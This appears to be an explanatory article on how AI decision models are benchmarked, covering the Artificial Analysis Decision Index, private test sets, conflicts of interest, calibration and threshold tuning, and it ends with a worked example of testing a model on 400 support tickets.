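Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Ross and colleagues published When2Call, so anyone can look for faulty questions in it, but only Artificial Analysis can do that for AA-Paperclip. Artificial Analysis has had to correct its tests before. In September it fixed "errors and ambiguities" in the answer key to AA-LCR, its test of reasoning over long texts, and in October it revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience.

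Labeling mistakes matter more in AA-Paperclip than in most tests, because one wrong label makes the answer key for a whole document faulty. About 1.5% of the documents have a faulty key if one label in a thousand is wrong, and 14% do if one in a hundred is wrong.

In the published results, Haiku matched the answer key on every question for 92% of the documents, so at most 8% can contain a wrong label, unless Haiku's answers contain the same errors as the key. That could happen if a similar language model helped to write the labels. A faulty key would lower the scores of all models that answer correctly, so it would change the ranking less than the scores. The larger danger is that the key favours models that make the same errors.

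For AA-Omniscience v1.1, the company has published a sample of questions on which accuracy and hallucination rates are consistent with those on the private set. The sample gives outsiders some idea of the quality of the rest. In the launch announcement, the company mentions no similar sample for AA-Paperclip, which has twice the weight of AA-Omniscience-Decision.

### Makers who supply the tests

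EvalSafe-O*NET-AA raises a different problem, because it builds on a benchmark by TypeSafe, whose model Jev is in the ranking. A company that designs a test knows better than its rivals what the test rewards. It may also have developed its model and its benchmark around the same idea of a good answer, which would favour the model even if the company didn't intend to cheat. When2Call also comes from a company, NVIDIA, but NVIDIA isn't among the 13 makers in the leaderboard's charts.

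If TypeSafe has an advantage, it hasn't been enough to put Jev near the top. Jev 1.14 scored below the three leading decision models at launch. Anyone who distrusts the test can remove it from a model's index score by subtracting 15% of the model's EvalSafe-O*NET-AA score and dividing the result by 0.85.

Artificial Analysis regularly uses tests from companies with a stake in the results. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index Alliance*, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a ranking for cyber defence that combines open benchmarks with ones contributed by partners. The launch partners include NVIDIA and IBM, which both develop AI models. Two days after releasing version 2 of the Decision Index, Artificial Analysis announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch a benchmark of office work. Google is one of the makers on the Decision Index leaderboard.

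Artificial Analysis also earns money from the industry it measures. In its report on the third quarter of 2025, it advertises a premium research service for businesses and says that companies "driving the frontier of AI" trust its public platform. A testing company with such customers has a reason to avoid offending them, but a stronger one to protect its reputation, since nobody would pay for rankings if they believed companies could buy a better position.

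Artificial Analysis defends its approach by pointing to its independence and openness. It states on the leaderboard that it runs all the evaluations itself, so no model maker can choose a favourable prompt or leave out bad results. It publishes the weights and scoring formulas. For the Intelligence Index, it also publishes many of its prompts, the number of times it runs each test and the models it uses as judges, and it lists transparency among its principles.

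Artificial Analysis has also reported findings that make its top-ranked models look less impressive, which suggests it isn't trying to flatter their makers. In the launch announcement, it attributed the top AA-Symmetry scores to abstention, and in December it gave the same explanation for Snap 1.3's gain on HLE-MultiChoice.

Critics of private tests can still object that the public has to take the hidden 45% on trust. An outside auditor could address much of that objection while keeping the documents private. If the auditor checked 150 randomly chosen AA-Paperclip documents and found no wrong labels, we could be 95% confident that less than about 2% of all the AA-Paperclip documents have wrong labels.

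## Do other tests of decision models agree?

Outsiders can't rerun the private part of the Decision Index, but they can test decision models on other questions. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, found 28 papers on such models from the nine days after Jev's launch, and many more followed. In most outside tests, as in the index, strong language models are still more accurate than decision models on hard questions. The tests differ on which decision model is best, because the ranking changes with the task.

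### Failures of an apartment-leasing agent

Husain and Saha gave six decision models 100 records of an AI agent that handles enquiries about apartments. People had already marked each record as a pass or a failure, such as a booking that didn't go through or a customer whom the agent should have handed to a human. Each model returned the probability that a record contained a failure, and any record at or above the threshold counted as flagged. Two measures describe the result:

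- **Precision** is the share of flagged records that really contain a failure.
- **Recall** is the share of all failures that the model flags.

If 40 of the records contained failures and a model flagged 40 records, 32 of them correctly, its precision and recall would both be 80%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a record catches more failures but usually raises more false alarms.

Husain and Saha would require an automatic alert system to score at least 80% on both measures. Perplexity's Decider 1.1 27B, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions API could do so at some threshold, but Jev 1.13, Liquid d1 and Clef Flash could not. OpenAI's model separated failures from passes best.

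They chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model with 80% precision and 80% recall scores 0.80, but one with 100% precision and 50% recall scores only 0.67. They recommend five-fold cross-validation, which splits the labelled records into five parts, picks the threshold on four of them and measures the result on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used once for measurement. Liquid d1 and Clef Flash gained more from tuning than the three models that met the minimum.

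The test is small, with 100 records and 40 failures. A measured recall of 80% therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%, so a model that just missed the minimum may be as good as one that just met it.

The test also measures how well a model's outputs separate failures from passes, not how well calibrated they are. In Husain and Saha's invented example, a model gives every failure 0.40 and every pass 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 sorts the records perfectly, but if half of them were failures, the model's Decision Score would be only about 66. Husain and Saha therefore call the models' outputs scores, and treat calibration as a further step that makes them more useful as estimates of confidence.

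### Five models, same versions, different order

The leasing test didn't use the same version of any decision model in Artificial Analysis's launch results. The index included Jev 1.14 and Decider v1.2, each one release later than the version in the leasing test. Both tests included GPT-6 Luna, but Artificial Analysis ran it as a language model that reasons in text, while Husain and Saha used it through the Decisions API.

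*XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) is a closer match. It covers 122 languages and eleven decision models, including five of the versions that Husain and Saha tested. It reports skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of a simple reference. On the three groups of questions below, the reference gives every option the same probability. A perfect model has a skill of 1, and a model only as good as the reference has a skill of 0.

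| Model | 80% precision and recall on leasing records | Mixed questions in 12 languages | Exams written in each language | Does one sentence follow from another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1.1 27B | yes | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Jev 1.13 | no | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Liquid d1 | no | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Clef Flash | no | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| OpenAI Decisions | yes, best of six | between 0.45 and 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.06 |

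OpenAI's model ranked first on the leasing records and the exams but last on the sentence questions, where it did slightly worse than a model that gives every option the same probability.

Decider 1.1 did well on all four. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also placed it ahead of Jev 1.13, and Jev ahead of Clef Flash, at sorting search results by relevance. Decider's lead over Jev in these versions is therefore fairly well supported, though Clef Flash beat both at recognising what users wanted from a digital assistant. These results don't show whether Decider kept its lead after the next release of each model.

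Šuppa and Kopčan also measured how well the rankings agreed, comparing the ten models with complete results in pairs. The mixed questions and each other group of questions ranked a pair in the same order roughly 67% to 82% of the time, depending on the group. When they drew fresh questions from four of the same datasets, the agreement was about 95%. So the rankings differ mainly because the tasks differ, and more questions of the same kind would not remove the disagreement.

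These outside tests use public datasets, so models may have seen the questions in training, a risk that private tests avoid. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case. On MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, Jev 1.13 got 94% of the calculation-heavy questions right and 91% of the rest, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses. Two open language models did worse on the calculation-heavy questions than on the rest, as one would expect. The researchers consider exposure to the questions in training the most plausible explanation, but they can't confirm it without access to the training data.

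The Jev Decision Index, a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is easy to confuse with Artificial Analysis's Decision Index, but their scores are unrelated. The Jev index mainly ranks open imitations of Jev. The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), a machine-written article, counts 173 of them and puts Jev 1.14 in 13th place.

### JevBench puts price into the score

Benchmark Heaven scored 21 systems on version 1.2 of its own test, JevBench, on 20 September. The test had 534 decisions, of which 220 were hard. Each system could get up to 100 points each for intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. The overall score is the geometric mean of these four scores, which is the fourth root of their product.

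| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Overall | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 | 1 |
| SemIf, an open imitation of Jev | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | 74.7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low), language model | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, language model | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 | 15 |

One low figure lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. DeepSeek's four figures average 70.5, but its overall score is 57.8. In the published results, a tenfold rise in price lowers the cost figure by about 30 points.

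Price can make a large difference to a score. The fast tier of classifier.dev, a classification service, runs on Jev but scored 84.8, more than nine points above Jev itself. Its subscription costs a third of a cent per thousand decisions if a customer uses the whole allowance, compared with four cents for Jev. At Jev's price, the fast tier would have scored about 75. Benchmark Heaven left it out of the ranking so that the same model would not appear twice.

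Artificial Analysis keeps cost and time out of the Decision Index score and reports them beside it. If JevBench counted only intelligence and calibration, DeepSeek would come first among its ranked systems, Luna second and Jev third. Two language models also led the Decision Index at launch, so the two benchmarks agree more about quality than their published rankings suggest. A combined score suits a buyer who weighs quality against price the way the score does, but a hospital that would pay ten times as much for fewer mistakes needs the separate figures.

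Jev's first place also depends on estimates. Benchmark Heaven had no bill for SemIf, so it estimated what a commercial provider would charge. An estimate about 15% lower would have tied SemIf with Jev. It also doubled the measured response time of systems it ran on its own servers, then added 0.15 seconds, to imitate a busy service.

Other evidence also shows the gap on hard questions. Tang and Zheng report that, in one study of models as judges, Jev trailed GPT-6 Astra by only 1.3 points on the easier RewardBench but by 14.6 on JudgeBench and 19.8 on the hard part of RM-Bench. They also warn that several papers found Jev equal to a language model on tests where nearly every strong model scored close to 100%.

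The tests conflict on calibration. In JevBench, both language models in the table are better calibrated than Jev. *General Decision Models* (2026), which tested models on 36 datasets, found the strongest decision models better calibrated than every language model it included. The two tests used different questions and different language models. *General Decision Models* also includes decision models that its own researchers built, so it isn't a neutral comparison.

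### Arize's knockout, and the effect of wording

Arize makes software for monitoring and evaluating AI systems. In its October test, Bennett (2026), in *Decision model benchmark*, put eight decision models, including Jev 1.13, Kev, Liquid d1 and Clef 27B, through three rounds:

- The models looked for hallucinations, meaning claims that the source documents don't support, in answers from the RAGTruth dataset.
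- They judged the output of language models using Phoenix, Arize's open-source evaluation tool.
- They chose which tool or skill an AI agent should use.

The leading models had similar accuracy. They differed more in speed, price, where a company can run them, and how much a question's wording affected their answers. Bennett reports that most of the models flipped their answers when he asked a question "the wrong way".

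Arize has a commercial interest, because its paid product can use Jev as a judge, and an article showing that decision models work well for evaluation helps sell that product. It has less reason to favour one decision model over another, and Bennett makes a case for Clef 27B. In the Decision Index, Clef was well behind the leaders on documents and expensive to run. Both results can be right, since Arize tested different tasks and a few questions can decide a knockout among closely matched models.

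*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared two ways of asking a model which of two responses is better: a direct choice and a checklist of smaller questions. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge prefers the response that follows the instructions, the checklist raised Clef's accuracy by 17.2 percentage points (95% interval 12.4 to 22.0). It barely changed Decider 1.2's accuracy on LLMBar but raised it by 6.9 points on RM-Bench. A comparison that uses the same question form for every model may therefore partly measure which model that form suits.

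### What 32 cents showed about 9,081 products

paddo's trial on 9,081 pairs of shop listings used real work instead of a benchmark, but tested only Jev. Its most useful result was a diagnosis. Jev classed 4,216 of the pairs as different products from the same brand, such as a shampoo and the conditioner in the matching bottle. paddo had assumed that pairs with the same brand and size but only loosely similar names were probably different shades of one product. Jev rejected such pairs five times as often as it accepted them.

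Evidence of accuracy is thinner. Of the 50 verdicts that paddo read, 20 were rejections, all correct, and 20 were confirmed matches, two of them arguable. If both were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate among confirmed matches is about 3% to 30%, or about 55 to 590 false matches among all 1,952. A price-comparison site could tolerate the low end but probably not the high end. Paddo doesn't let anything act on the verdicts yet.

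### Why calibration does not carry over

Deußer and colleagues ran Jev 1.13 on 37 datasets covering many kinds of question. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The gap was 0.003 for identifying the language of a text, 0.087 for sorting banking messages and 0.279 for naming the emotion in a message. A user who had checked Jev only on language identification would not have expected the much larger gaps on the other two tasks. Islam had also found Jev overconfident on banking messages.

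The accuracy of Jev's probabilities also depends on the type of question. On single yes/no questions, its average probability of "yes" was 47%, slightly below the true share of 52%. When a request included many labels, such as 28 emotions, the average was 21%, although only 4% of the correct answers were "yes". Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that a message usually expresses only one or two emotions.

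A score's meaning can depend on how common the cases are, even when the question stays the same. Suppose a model has 80% precision and 80% recall on a sample in which 40% of the leasing records contain failures. It raises false alarms on 8 of every 60 good records. In ordinary traffic, perhaps only 5% of records contain failures. Out of 1,000 records, the same model at the same threshold would catch 40 of the 50 failures and raise about 127 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 24%.

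People's standards for relevance also differ. Zhuang and colleagues compared Jev's probabilities with the judgements of human assessors, who don't count a passage as relevant if it is merely related to the search. On a 2021 test, the assessors accepted only 66% of the passages that Jev rated above 0.9.

The researchers corrected this with Platt scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies by one number, adds another, and converts back. The first number spreads out or squeezes the probabilities, and the second shifts them all up or down. With both numbers fitted on 2,257 judgements from 2019, Jev's Brier score on the 2021 test, which used similar searches, fell from 0.213 to 0.147. On four collections from other fields, the same correction worsened the average Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214.

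A threshold set in one language may not work in another. Šuppa and Kopčan set thresholds on English questions so that 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. On the sentence questions, the error rate in German and French ranged from 7.8% to 12.4% for the six models they could assess. On requests to a digital assistant, error rates mostly stayed near 5%, but fewer answers met the threshold. Jev's answers met it on 47% of the English requests and 11% of the Swahili ones.

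Some models are well calibrated on some tasks. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Liquid d1 was right on 98% of the 867 questions it answered with at least 0.9 confidence, and on 63% of the questions it answered with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. But averaging over several tasks can hide poor calibration on individual ones. Tang and Zheng describe a study of Jev in which the calibration error was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but typically 0.168 on a single benchmark. The pooled error was lower because overconfidence on some benchmarks offset underconfidence on others.

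### Checking a model on 400 tickets

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing a model on its own cases. The model calls cost little; Deußer and colleagues paid $9.15 for 346,009 requests to Jev. The labels cost more because people have to supply them, but a few hundred are enough to start.

Suppose a support desk has 400 recent tickets and knows the right team for each. It first works out its costs. A clerk takes 20 cents' worth of time to assign a ticket, and a ticket sent to the wrong team costs $1. The desk runs the model once on all 400 tickets, saves the answers and confidences, and splits the tickets at random into two halves. On the first half, it tries several thresholds. The results here are invented:

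| Threshold | Tickets accepted | Wrong | Clerk time saved | Cost of mistakes | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | 1 | $18 | $1 | $17 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 4 | $24 | $4 | $20 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 8 | $30 | $8 | $22 |
| 0.70 | 165 | 14 | $33 | $14 | $19 |
| 0.50 | 190 | 28 | $38 | $28 | $10 |

The best threshold is 0.80. Lowering it to 0.70 would accept 15 more tickets and save $3 of clerk time, but six of them would go to the wrong team.

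The desk then applies the same 0.80 threshold to the second half. Say it accepts 146 tickets and gets 11 wrong, for a net saving of $18.20. This estimate is more reliable than the $22, which is probably too high because the desk picked the threshold that suited the first half best. The error rate on the accepted tickets is 7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 13%. Accepting answers saves money as long as fewer than 20% are wrong, so 200 tickets are enough to show that the model is worth using, but not to choose between two models with error rates of 7% and 8%.

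Random samples contain few examples of rare problems. If 5% of records contain a failure, a random sample of 300 records will include only about 15 failures, and catching 12 of those is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 55% to 93%. The company can add known failures to the sample to measure recall better, but it must then recalculate precision to reflect the share of failures in its real traffic.

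Tuning the threshold helps only if the model can tell the cases apart. Deußer and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,000 examples and applied them to new ones. This raised Jev's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75 for spotting unfair clauses in terms of service. It changed nothing when Jev had to decide whether clauses were void under German law, because 0.5 was already the best threshold and Jev often couldn't distinguish void clauses from valid ones.

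The comparison should also include a cheap language model, with the same tickets in each half. Of five papers in which a decision model passed uncertain cases to a stronger model, Tang and Zheng found that only one had tested a cheap language model in the decision model's place. On the outside benchmark in that paper, the cheap language model cost less and was no less accurate.
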